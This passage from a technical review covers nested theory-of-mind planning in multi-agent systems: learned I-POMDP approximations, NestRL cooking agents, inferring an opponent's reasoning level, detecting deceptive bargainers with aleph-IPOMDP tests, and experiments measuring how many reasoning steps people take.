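| 6 × 6 | 0.858 | 0.851 | 0.940 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.812 | 0.804 | 0.820 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.820 | 0.790 | 0.690 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.694 | 0.743 | 0.330 |
| ACES building | 0.830 | 0.842 | – |
| Fr-camp building | 0.820 | 0.803 | – |
| Orebro building | 0.890 | 0.950 | – |
| UW building | 0.940 | 0.910 | – |

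The network's performance is close to its expert's on the small grids and better on the two largest. Zhang and Doshi attribute the expert's decline to the longer planning horizon, which makes it choose listening, which has a small penalty, over moving. The QMDP approximation they used to compute the expert's plan probably contributes. A 12 by 12 grid has about 115 free cells, but a reading can take only 16 values, so many cells look alike and a robot often has to move to find out where it is. QMDP assigns no value to moving to gain information, because it assumes the state will be known from the next step on.

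The network moves more than the expert, so it reaches the gold more often but also hits more obstacles. On the 12 by 12 grids, it hit an obstacle in 10 per cent of tasks, compared with 4 per cent for the expert. The network may move more because Zhang and Doshi discarded the expert's failed runs before training, which removed the runs where the expert listened until time ran out.

They also removed parts of the network one at a time and retrained it on the 6 by 6 grids:

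| Version | Success | Opened a wrong door | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.851 | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Without belief update | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.115 |
| Without the prediction of j | 0.744 | 0.110 | 0.170 |
| Without separate movement models | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.875 |

Predicting j raises the success rate by about 11 percentage points. Zhang and Doshi write that the network does worse on every measure without this prediction, but in their results it opens wrong doors less than half as often without it. A modest effect makes sense because j matters in this game only when it takes the gold. The other two parts are indispensable. Without the separate movement models, the network has to learn all movement through the joint kernel and almost always runs into something.

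### An expert with the same assumptions

This network keeps nearly all of I-POMDP Lite, including the assumption that j sees the state. But the network Zhang and Doshi tested has only one nested level, with j at level 0 and i at level 1. An error in a lower policy therefore cannot pass up through a chain of softmax responses, and the results cannot show whether learning still works when errors do pass up through several levels.

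Training adds its own errors. The belief module and the nested MDP module each learn a separate copy of the transition function, so i can predict j with one model of the world and track the state with another. The designer also fixes the number of passes K for each size of grid. Each pass spreads the value of the gold by one cell, so with too few passes a distant robot has no reason to walk towards the gold.

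A subtler problem is that the belief module receives j's real action during training, but the nested MDP module's guess during testing. If the nested MDP module gives a 60 per cent chance that j is opening the door to the gold, and the network picks that action, the belief update moves both robots to neighbouring cells as though j had certainly opened the door. The I-POMDP Lite equation, which sums over j's actions, would keep the 40 per cent chance that j had not.

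None of the success rates measure how well the Nested-MDP describes other agents, because j follows a Nested-MDP policy in the training data. The network therefore learns to predict an agent that fits the Nested-MDP's assumptions.

### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Networks can also speed up the search through j's beliefs while keeping those beliefs in the model. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) starts from the sampled beliefs of an I-POMDP. Most of a particle filter's computation goes to hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. If a network can use the behaviour so far to propose likely hypotheses, a handful of particles may be enough. The method is called amortised because most of the computation happens once, during training.

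One network, shared by all levels, guesses the physical state. At each level above 0, another network guesses the other agent's goal. The program works out the other agent's belief from these guesses with an ordinary particle update, so no network has to produce a belief directly. It then checks every guess against the exact model. If m is a hypothesis about the state and the other agent's mind, o the observations so far, and q(m | o) the probability that the networks propose m, the hypothesis gets the weight

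$$w(m) = \frac{\Pr(m, o)}{q(m \mid o)}$$

Dividing by q corrects for bias in what the networks propose. Suppose j has two equally likely goals, A and B, and its last move had a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. Given that move, the correct probability of A is 0.75. A poor network might propose A 30 per cent of the time. Each A particle then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1, and each B particle gets 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.14. With many particles, A's share of the total weight is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75.

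Training starts at the lowest level. The designer simulates agents at that level, trains networks to recover the hidden states and goals from the simulated behaviour, and uses those networks to speed up the simulation of the next level. Jha and colleagues applied this procedure up to level 2.

The first task, Construction, has two agents on a 20 by 20 grid with ten blocks. Alice, at level 0, wants to put two particular blocks together, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob, at level 1, infers Alice's goal and then either helps or hinders her. A level-2 observer watches both agents and infers whether Bob is helping or hindering. Combining Alice's 45 possible goals with Bob's two gives 90 hypotheses. With six particles, the observer was about as accurate as exact inference over all 90.

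The network that guessed Alice's goal was right only about 17 per cent of the time, but random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time. The network's guesses are then checked against the model, and this check can pick out the true goal if it is among them. If a proposal gives the true goal a probability of 0.17, six draws will include it at least once about two times in three, while six uniform draws from 45 goals would include it about one time in eight. In the experiment, uniform proposals were much less accurate, and so was ToMnet, an earlier network that maps behaviour directly to an answer without modelling either agent's reasoning.

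The second task puts three cars at a simulated intersection where buildings and other cars block the drivers' views. Drivers can steer, accelerate, brake or honk, and they honk when they infer that another driver has not noticed a nearby car. The observer has to predict a car's next action, and so must infer what its driver believes about the others. With nine particles, the new method was about as accurate as exact inference with 72. ToMnet never predicted a honk correctly, and its accuracy fell sharply late in each episode, when the cars were close together and had to coordinate. The new method still outperformed ToMnet and uniform proposals when Jha and colleagues added a fourth car, or replaced one driver with one who ignored the other cars.

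With the networks, inference needs 15 times fewer particles in Construction and 8 times fewer at the intersection. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the program restarts the sampling from the first step whenever a new action arrives. It does this because the networks' guesses are more accurate when they are given more data. Over 40 steps, the program evaluates 820 steps per particle instead of 40. The designer also has to run the exact method, or a close substitute, to generate the training data, so the networks save computation overall only if they are used for many later inferences.

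This approach keeps the explicit levels, the beliefs, the goals and the planning model that scores each hypothesis, but training adds the risk that the correct hypothesis is missing. Reweighting can correct for a goal that the networks propose too rarely, but not for one that they never propose. If j has an unusual goal, every particle may be wrong, and the weights will still add up to 1 and favour the least bad particle. At higher levels, a missing hypothesis can also distort the modelled j's inferences and therefore its actions.

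Jha and colleagues tested only inference. Their observer earned no reward and did not have to plan, and it watched simulated agents whose reasoning matched the model's assumptions.

### A memory in place of a belief

Learning can also replace the planning. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, trained agents for a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks prepare a salad together. A counter divides the kitchen. All three recipes need one ingredient from each side, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without talking. They play several episodes in a row, which lets them learn about each other.

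The method, NestRL, trains agents in a strict hierarchy. The level-0 agents are scripted cooks, each making one recipe whatever its partner does. The level-1 agents learn by trial and error to work with all the scripted cooks. Biswas and colleagues then freeze the level-1 agents, so that they stop learning, and train the level-2 agent with them. A frozen agent still adapts within a game, because its policy responds to what its partner has done.

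In place of an I-POMDP's belief about the partner, NestRL has a recurrent network, which reads the game step by step and compresses it into a short list of numbers, the embedding z:

$$z_t = f(h_t), \qquad a_{i,t} \sim \pi(a_i \mid o_{i,t}, z_t)$$

Here h_t is the history of i's observations and actions, and π chooses the next action from the current observation and z. Training adjusts f and π together to increase reward, and z need not contain probabilities. If a partner who picks up a tomato requires a different response from one who picks up an onion, the agent gets more reward when z differs between the two cases, so training tends to separate them. The embedding therefore retains what was useful with the training partners, unlike a belief, which retains everything relevant to predicting the partner.

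In an early version of the work, Biswas and colleagues tested the level-2 agent with eight simulated partners that it had not met in training. It succeeded in 0.90 of episodes when each round had five episodes, and in 0.935 when each had 25. PACE, a network trained to identify its partner, scored 0.55 and 0.61. Each partner was tested for ten rounds, but the figures rest on less evidence than that. Every score for a single partner is a multiple of 0.2 in the short test and of 0.04 in the long one, as if all ten rounds had produced the same score. The level-2 agent's per-partner scores in the long test average 0.98, not the reported 0.935.

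The comparison also mixed two differences, since PACE had a different training objective and had practised only with scripted cooks. The current version separates them by training each network both ways and testing it with ten new level-1 partners:

| Network | Trained with scripted partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| PACE | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Generalist | 0.53 | 0.87 |
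| LiAM | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| LiAMx | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| LiLi | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Each row has its own set of partners, so the table is more useful for judging the effect of training than for ranking the networks. All six networks improve, which suggests that the choice of training partners matters more than the details of the network. However, the test favours nested training, because every partner is at level 1, the level that the level-2 agent trained with.

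However, an agent trained one level up can still do well with simpler partners. In a second game, two agents must stand next to the same fruit and collect it together. The level-2 agent succeeded 94 per cent of the time with scripted partners and 86 per cent with adaptive ones. The best agent trained only with scripted partners succeeded 95 per cent of the time with scripted partners and 58 per cent with adaptive ones.

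### Waiting, leading and probing

The trained cooks behave much like the robots in the narrow passage. A level-1 agent does not know which recipe its scripted partner will make, so it waits, and commits second in 85.5 per cent of episodes. The level-2 agent has trained with agents that wait, so it commits first in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and its partner usually follows. Two level-2 agents might therefore each start a different recipe.

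In a harder version of the kitchen there are six recipes, and each partner can make only two of them. The level-2 agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching its partner. If the ingredient suited the partner, the partner picked up one of its own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 if it did not. A Nested-MDP cannot produce this kind of probing. When its first choice was unsuitable, the agent switched to a suitable ingredient in 61 per cent of episodes, but succeeded in only 21 per cent of those. Its overall success rate was still 0.77, mainly because its first choice was suitable 87 per cent of the time.

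Biswas and colleagues also gave the game to GPT-6.1, a language model from OpenAI, without training it for the task. It succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes when partners could make every recipe, slightly more than NestRL, but in only 33 per cent when they could not. In the harder kitchen, its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first episode with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it was slowly learning what the partner could make.

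### What frozen partners prevent

Freezing the lower level is also meant to keep agents that learn together from developing private signals that no one else understands, such as a detour that means "onion salad". Agents that Biswas and colleagues trained together succeeded in every episode with their own partners but in only 18.75 per cent of episodes with partners from other training runs. For the six networks with nested training, the success rate dropped by between 5 and 28 percentage points.

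Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training prevents private signals from developing at any level, because a frozen partner cannot learn a new one. The proof assumes that the scripted cooks use no private signals and that each learner ends up playing a best response to every partner it trained with. Real training only approximates the second condition.

The method preserves the order of the levels in the exact hierarchy and the rule that each level responds to the one below. It gives up the explicit models, so nobody can read off what the agent expects its partner to do, or change one assumption about the partner without retraining. Its failures can also be harder to notice. An exact planner's probabilities may all fall to zero, which shows that something is wrong, whereas this method always produces an embedding and an action, however unusual the partner's behavior.

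People are a natural test of this weakness because they were not among the simulated training partners. In the current version, 25 people each played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE. Their results improved during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. They also rated NestRL as more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 against 2.56 for PACE. The participants did not play with the NestRL network trained only on scripted cooks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the nested training.

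## Opponents whose reasoning level is unknown or higher

A planner that assumes the wrong level for the other agent can do worse than one with no model of that agent. Two level-1 cars crashed at the crossing, while two level-0 cars only waited. Agent i can reduce this risk by estimating j's level from j's actions, if j's level is among those i considers.

### Estimating the level from play

Let p(l) be i's probability that j reasons at level l. After i sees j take action a_j in state s, Bayes' rule gives

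$$p'(l) = \frac{\pi_j^l(s,a_j)\,p(l)}{\sum_{m}\pi_j^m(s,a_j)\,p(m)}$$

Each level's probability rises or falls according to how probable that level made j's action. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, add a parameter β to this update, raising each product of prior and likelihood to the power 1/β before rescaling. At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and as β approaches 0 all the probability moves to the most likely level. The policies also need some noise, as in the Social MDPs, or one mistake by j would permanently rule out its true level.

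Suppose i meets the same driver j three times at the crossing, where a crash loses 100 and waiting loses 1. Agent i considers strict levels 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, and assumes that a driver at any level takes its best action with probability 0.9. At the first two meetings, the best action for a driver at level 0 or 2 is to wait, and for a driver at level 1 it is to go. At the third, i has stopped to let out a passenger and would lose reward by driving off. A level-0 driver still treats i's next move as random, so its best action is to wait. Drivers at levels 1 and 2 predict that i will stay, so their best action is to go.

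| What i has seen | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| j waits | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| j waits again | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| j goes while i lets out a passenger | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The first two observations almost rule out level 1, but they cannot separate levels 0 and 2, which act alike at an ordinary crossing. Observing more ordinary crossings would not help. As long as i meets j only at ordinary crossings, it does not need to tell the two levels apart, because its best response to both is the same. The distinction matters once the two levels would act differently, as they do at the third meeting.

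Now suppose the driver is at level 2 but i considers only levels 0 and 1. After the same three observations, i is 90 per cent sure that j is at level 0, although a level-0 driver would have made j's last move only one time in ten. If ordinary crossings and passenger stops keep alternating, i's belief swings back and forth without settling, even though j's behaviour is regular. Each time j waits at an ordinary crossing, the odds of level 0 to level 1 rise by a factor of nine, and each time j goes at a passenger stop, they fall by the same factor.

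If either candidate were correct, about half of j's moves would have to be slips, when only one in ten should be. Bayes' rule cannot detect this mismatch because it only compares the candidates with each other.

### Acting while the level is uncertain

Even with a correct belief about the other driver's level, i can choose badly by responding only to the most likely level. Suppose i believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the other driver is level-0 and will wait, and a 40 per cent chance that the driver is level-1 and will go. The best response to the more likely level is to go, which loses 40 on average, while waiting loses 1.

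Zhu and Lin's framework covers a range of planners that weigh all the candidate policies for j. The planner looks ahead n steps, updating its belief after each action j might take, then m more steps with the belief fixed, and uses a rough estimate of the value after that. If n is infinite, this is the exact solution of a POMDP in which j's policy is a hidden part of the state. If n is 0 and m is infinite, the planner averages the candidate policies and solves an MDP, as the Nested-MDP does. If n and m are both 0, it can solve one MDP per candidate and average the action values, which is QMDP again.

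In the narrow passage, when i puts equal weight on j being a level-0 and a level-1 robot, all three planners wait first and, if they then update their beliefs and replan, cross at the second step. The planners differ when i must give up some reward to find out j's level. With n = 0, i would never stop at a crossing just to see how j reacts, because it assigns no value to what it would learn.

Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on grids where i has to reach a goal without hitting anyone. The candidates were the other agents' possible destinations, not their reasoning levels, but the belief update is the same. On an 8 by 8 map with one other agent, an MDP planner that never changed its belief took 6.62 steps on average, and one that updated its belief took 4.76. These averages count any run with a collision as taking the maximum number of steps allowed.

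Zhu and Lin also used opponents that sometimes chase i, which none of the candidates would do. The results below are for a 12 by 12 map with four agents.

| Planner | Steps against mostly goal-seeking opponents | Steps against opponents that sometimes chase i |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ignoring others | 13.40 | 20.89 |
| Tree search with a belief over destinations | 8.26 | 13.65 |
| Safe agent | 13.53 | 11.43 |
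| Safe agent that goes round stopped neighbours | 8.44 | 11.76 |

A safe agent rules out any move that could end in a collision, whatever its neighbours do next, and otherwise takes the shortest path. A second version also goes round stopped neighbours. With four agents, this version nearly matches the tree search against goal-seeking opponents and does better against chasers. With 50 agents, both versions beat the tree search by a wide margin against chasers. Against goal-seeking opponents, the second version is also well ahead, but the plain one is only slightly ahead. The tree search lacks the time to look far ahead with 50 agents, so the four-agent results are better evidence that caution helps when the models are wrong.

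### Choosing among ready-made responses

Computing a new plan for every belief takes time, so a designer may prefer to prepare one response per level and choose among them during play. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* compares ways to make this choice. In its test game, a team of two pursuers tries to catch an evader on a 25 by 25 grid before it reaches its destination. Buildings often hide the evader. One pursuer flies above them and has a wide view, but only the other, on the ground, can catch the evader.

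The researchers built a strict hierarchy of nine evader policies and nine pursuer policies. The lowest evader ignores the pursuers and mixes the shortest path with random moves. Each pursuer policy is an approximate best response to one of the evaders. The evader keeps the same policy throughout a game, and the pursuers do not know which one it is. At every step, a selector picks one of the nine pursuer policies to supply the next move.

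The usual selector is a classifier, which estimates the evader's level from the game so far and picks the response trained for the most likely level. The researchers trained one classifier on games between fixed pairs of policies and another on games in which the classifier itself was choosing. A third selector, μ, skips the estimate and learns by trial and error to maximise

$$\sum_{l} p(l)\,J(\mu,\pi_j^l)$$

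where p(l) is the known probability of meeting level l and J is the pursuers' expected discounted reward against that level.

The reward-trained selector earned 11.2 per cent more than the classifier trained on its own games and 19.8 per cent more than the other classifier, whose accuracy started to fall after about five steps. The selector used the response paired with the evader's true level only intermittently, and late in the game no more often than a random choice would. Yet the nine responses did differ in performance. When a single response was played for the whole game, the paired one won 32 per cent more often on average than the others.

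One explanation is that each response was trained for a whole game, so after several switches the pursuers may be in positions that rarely or never came up when the paired response was trained. To test this, the researchers let a classifier play for a while, then revealed the evader's true level and switched permanently to the paired response. The later the switch, the less reward the pursuers received, and with a long enough delay they received less than with the reward-trained selector. That last result would be expected even if the explanation were wrong, since a very late switch leaves the classifier playing for nearly the whole game. The reward also fell rapidly as the delay first began to grow, which is better evidence, although the classifier's early mistakes could account for some of that fall.

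The reward-trained selector took 60 per cent less training than a policy trained from scratch to choose the pursuers' moves, and did about as well. That figure excludes the 340 million steps spent training the hierarchy, but both methods need the hierarchy to supply the evaders.

The researchers prove no guarantees for any of the selectors and leave performance bounds to future work. They tested only one game, in which every evader used one of the nine policies from training. The reward-trained selector does not need to identify the evader's level, but it could still fail against an evader whose policy is unlike those nine.

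### Reasoning too deeply

An agent that cannot estimate j's level might reason as deeply as it can, to be safe. In *R2-B2*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the opponent does not reason at all. They call the randomising player level 0, so the levels here are one lower than theirs. Two agents repeatedly play a game with payoffs they must learn. Each has 100 actions, and after every round it updates its estimate of the payoff for each pair of actions. It then predicts what the other will do and picks the action for which the estimated payoff plus a margin for uncertainty is highest.

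When j randomised, i did best at level 0, which responds to j's actual probabilities. At levels 1 and 2, i did worse because it responded to a specific action that j had probably not chosen, but it still did better than if it had also randomised. Dai and colleagues suggest that some actions are poor whatever j does, and that i avoids them even when it responds to a wrong prediction. This protection depends on the game. At the crossing, each action is the right one against some opponent, so a wrong prediction can cause a crash.

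Dai and colleagues prove that i's average shortfall from the best single action in hindsight goes to zero if i reasons exactly one level above j. This guarantee does not apply if i has the wrong level. When both agents receive the same payoff, an agent that wrongly thinks it is the deeper reasoner still benefits, because its partner predicts it correctly. When one agent's gain is the other's loss, the error hurts the mistaken agent. In those games, a level-0 agent facing a level-1 opponent lost less than a level-1 agent facing a level-2 opponent. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the level-0 agent preparing for a range of actions instead of a single wrong one.

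### Letting the traffic set the level

If every car runs the same software, the designer can assign levels instead of inferring them. In *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) assign level 1 or 2 to each car at an intersection, depending on how close the car is to a point of conflict, how dense the traffic is and whether other paths cross its own. The levels change as the situation changes.

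Level 0 in this planner is a cautious starting plan for each car, computed as if the others kept their present speeds. A level-1 car expects the others to follow these plans, and a level-2 car anticipates what level-1 cars will do. Each car runs a tree search over 15 possible manoeuvres per step, discarding any that would cause a collision. To reduce computation, it considers only cars that would reach the same point at about the same time.

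Giving cars different reasoning levels can break the symmetry that leaves identical planners stuck. With eight cars, half turning left and half going straight, Lin and colleagues report that their planner had no collisions and got 95.3 per cent of the cars through. A plain tree search that did not anticipate the other cars in this way had a collision rate of 21.6 per cent and got 65.1 per cent through. Their planner took 61 milliseconds to compute a move, compared with 117 for the tree search.

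The statistical analysis uses ten trials, and a planner that collided in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a collision. Two cars with the same level do not anticipate each other's choices, so they rely on the collision check. The method assumes that every car can see all the others, and the tests did not include drivers who ignore their assigned levels. The method therefore works for two cars with the same program but does not solve the problem of an unfamiliar opponent.

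### How a deeper reasoner misleads a shallower one

The actions of an unfamiliar opponent j may also mislead i about j's level. A finite hierarchy always leaves out opponents at i's own level or above, and a j that reasons at a higher level than i can compute how i will interpret each action. It can therefore choose actions that give i false beliefs and then exploit i's response.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a repeated bargaining game. (The paper counts levels from −1, so the levels here are one higher.) In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered; otherwise, neither gets anything.

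The level-1 receiver, i, thinks the sender, j, is either a random player or one of two level-0 bargainers, one of which wants to keep at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. A level-0 bargainer opens with an offer near zero and raises it after each rejection, so i should keep rejecting until the offers stop improving. A random player is equally likely to make any offer, whatever i does, so i should accept anything.

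The actual sender, j, is at level 2 and pretends to be random so that i will accept low offers. If j opens by offering half, then with the level of noise used in the experiments, this offer is about 21 times more likely from a random player than from a level-0 bargainer. If i began with equal probabilities for the three types, it is now 91 per cent sure that j is random. From then on, j can make low offers without weakening that belief, because a random player makes low offers as often as high ones, while a level-0 bargainer would have repeated the offer that i accepted.

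Agent i therefore keeps accepting and never corrects its belief. On average, j kept between 40 and 70 per cent more than i expected. Pretending to be a random player works well for j because any sequence of offers is consistent with random play, and i has no reason to resist a random player.

Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in a zero-sum game. The game starts with a random choice between two payoff tables, whose entries are what the row player wins and the column player loses. Only the row player knows which table was chosen, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves.

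| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level-0 row player expects random columns, so it plays the top row in table 1 and the bottom row in table 2. A level-1 column player infers the table from this choice and picks the column where it loses nothing. A level-2 row player exploits that by playing the bottom row in table 1. The level-1 column player then concludes that they are playing table 2, picks the left column and loses 4. A level-3 column player would recognize the bluff, pick the right column and win 2. The level-2 row player cannot model such an opponent, so it attributes the unexpected choice to noise and keeps losing.

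### Noticing that no model fits

Agent i cannot work out what a j that reasons more deeply than it does is doing, but it can notice that j's behaviour does not fit any of its models. The ℵ-IPOMDP (aleph-IPOMDP) adds this check to an I-POMDP. After every round, it applies two tests to each candidate type.

The typicality test asks whether the candidate would plausibly have produced j's actions. If the candidate's actions do not depend on the past, i compares how often each action has occurred, f̂(a_j), with the probability f(a_j) that the candidate gives it. The candidate passes if, for every action,

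$$|\hat f(a_j)-f(a_j)| \le \delta\, f(a_j)$$

where δ sets how much deviation i tolerates. If the actions do depend on the past, i simulates many games with the candidate and runs each sequence of actions through gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. If j's sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, the candidate fails. This catches a supposedly random sender that makes the same low offer again and again.

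The reward test compares i's total reward so far with the totals expected against the candidate. i takes the range between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of its totals in the simulated games, and the candidate fails if i's real total falls outside that range. A deceiver may be able to make its actions look typical, but it gains only if i earns less than expected.

If a candidate fails either test, i excludes it for the rest of the game. Once i has excluded every candidate, it stops best-responding to its models and follows a fixed defensive policy. In a game of pure conflict, it picks the action with the best worst-case result. In the bargaining game, it rejects every further offer, which leaves both players with nothing. This policy also works as a threat, because a j that reasons more deeply can predict when i will switch to it and has a reason to avoid triggering the switch.

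In the experiments, the level-2 sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers to pass the typicality test and raise some of them to keep i's total within the expected range. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The sender that wanted to keep at least half refused to take part unless the tests were lenient, because the offers it would have had to make were not worthwhile. In the table game, the tests detected the level-3 column player. The row player switched to its worst-case policy, which amounts to playing honestly, and both players got zero.

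A smaller gap between the players does not always leave i better off. The receiver earned about as much as without the tests under some settings, and less than half as much under others. Alon and colleagues also acknowledge that the sender still hides its type by learning a new deception that satisfies the tests.

### What a false alarm costs

A random sender offers half on average, so agent i can expect about 6 units over 12 rounds by accepting everything. If the alarm goes off by mistake after the fourth round, agent i rejects the remaining offers and gives up about 4 of those units. The threat does not deter a random sender, because such a sender does not respond to rejections.

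Strict tests are likely to make mistakes. Alon and colleagues use ω = 0.3 in their illustrations, and under the published algorithm this setting accepts only the middle 40 per cent of totals. With a truly random sender, the total would usually fall outside that range, and a single failure rules the sender out permanently. A deceiver that knows the range can steer i's total into it. A strict test can therefore reject honest senders more often than dishonest ones.

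The tests are worth having only if deceivers are common enough. Suppose they raise i's reward from a deceiver from 2 units to 4, but set off a false alarm with 30 per cent of random senders, and i loses 4 units with each false alarm. This lowers i's reward by an average of 1.2 units per random sender, so the tests increase i's average reward only if more than 37.5 per cent of senders are deceivers.

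Agent i can estimate the rate of false alarms in advance by simulating its own candidates, but not how many deceivers it would miss, because it has no model of them. The best settings in the experiments also differed for the random sender and each of the two deceivers.

The alarm can also go off when a harmless j is noisier or more generous than i expected. In a strict hierarchy, even an opponent at a lower level than expected can trigger it, although i could easily have modelled that opponent. Including all lower levels among the candidates would prevent this error. Alon and colleagues also suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each candidate fits, so that i could respond to weak evidence with something less drastic than refusing every offer.

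They note that an oversensitive alarm could make a person seem paranoid without any deep reasoning about others' motives. Alon reports in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that agents at high levels see through bluffs but also read intentions into random or harmless behaviour. An agent that reasons one level deeper after every alarm might therefore replace one kind of false alarm with another.

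## Reasoning levels measured in people and language models

Agent i needs starting probabilities to infer an unfamiliar opponent's level, and a Nested-MDP keeps those probabilities for the whole game. A designer can get better probabilities from experiments on people and language models than from Hoang and Low's equal weights, although levels are hard to measure.

### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of reasoning steps separately for each group and game. They counted the random player as taking 0 steps, so a level-k planner takes k + 1 steps. Across 24 groups playing versions of the guessing game, the estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but they ranged from 0 to almost 5.

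| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community college students, in threes | 24 | 47.5 | 0.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

In 60 other games, the median estimate was 1.55, and half the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues therefore suggest an average of 1.5 for a new game. Under a Poisson distribution with that average, 22 per cent of people play randomly, 33 per cent are at level 0, 25 per cent at level 1, 13 per cent at level 2 and 7 per cent at higher levels.

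Higher stakes may make people reason further. Paying $4 a round instead of $1 roughly doubled the estimated reasoning level in one version of the guessing game, but the high-stakes group had only 14 people and the confidence intervals overlap.

A much larger study suggests that noise matters more than depth of reasoning. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Participants did not learn the outcome of one game before playing the next. The researchers scored each theory on a scale where random guessing gets 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the same kind of data gets 100 per cent.

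Nash equilibrium scored 24 per cent, while a model of noisy, risk-averse level-0 planners scored 82 per cent. Raising all the planners to level 1 and letting the amount of noise depend on the game increased the score to 96 per cent. Letting the level vary between games added only one more percentage point. People made more errors and took longer to decide in complex games. Most of the improvement came from modelling how well people responded to their own predictions, rather than how well they predicted others.

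### Thinking ahead in sequential games

Guessing games show how people reason about a single simultaneous choice. Hedden and Zhang (2002) instead had people take turns with an opponent, deciding whether to stop at the current cell of a payoff table or move to the next. To play well, participants had to predict what the opponent expected them to do later. Instead, they often chose as if the opponent looked only at the next cell.

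In *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games* (Goodie, Doshi and Young, 2012), students played against an opponent whose interests were directly opposed to theirs. One number in each cell therefore described both players' prospects, with high numbers favoring the student and low numbers favoring the opponent. The experimenters told students that they were playing someone in another room, but the opponent was a computer (Medical Xpress, 2010).

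Suppose the cells are numbered 3, 2, 1 and 4, in that order. Student i chooses whether to stop at 3. If i moves on, opponent j chooses whether to stop at 2, and if j moves on, i chooses between 1 and 4. A myopic j compares 2 with 1 and moves on, and i then takes the 4, so i should move on from 3. A predictive j foresees that i will take the 4 and stops at 2, so i should stop at 3.

In this competitive version, the students moved easily and consistently from the simpler reasoning to the deeper one. Longer games then produced behaviour consistent with one further level. Earlier failures may therefore have come partly from the effort of tracking two sets of payoffs.

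The example also shows why levels are hard to identify. A level-0 planner in j's place would treat i's last choice as a coin flip. If each cell is worth its number, the planner would expect an average of 2.5 after moving on, so it would stop at 2, as the predictive opponent would. A student who stays at 3 might therefore be expecting either type of opponent.

### I-POMDPs fitted to people

*Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, by Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), fitted I-POMDPs to the data from the longer games. In these experiments, different groups faced a myopic opponent, a predictive one, or a "super-predictive" one that reasoned a level deeper still. The fitted I-POMDP adds two human weaknesses to the standard model. Participants choose by a softmax, and they learn less from each observation than Bayes' rule says they should:

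$$p'(l) \propto p(l)\,\Pr(a_j \mid l)^{\kappa}$$

At κ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at κ = 0 the participant learns nothing. The fitted values were 0.16 for the group facing the myopic opponent, 0.05 for the group facing the predictive opponent and 0.22 for the group facing the super-predictive opponent. At κ = 0.05, a participant needs about 20 observations to shift their beliefs as far as Bayes' rule would after one.

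The model has a separate softmax parameter for the errors that participants expect from the opponent. Qu and colleagues estimated this parameter from "catch" games, in which moving on was the opponent's best action whatever its level, so a participant who expected the opponent to stop must have expected a mistake.

They compared this model with a version whose opponent makes no errors, with a random model, and with fictitious play, which relies only on the opponent's past moves. The table gives the mean squared errors, where lower is better.

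| Model | Choices, myopic opponent | Choices, super-predictive opponent | Predictions, myopic opponent | Predictions, super-predictive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, opponent makes errors | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| I-POMDP, opponent makes no errors | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0120 |
| Random | 0.0041 | 0.4502 | 0.0035 | 0.3807 |

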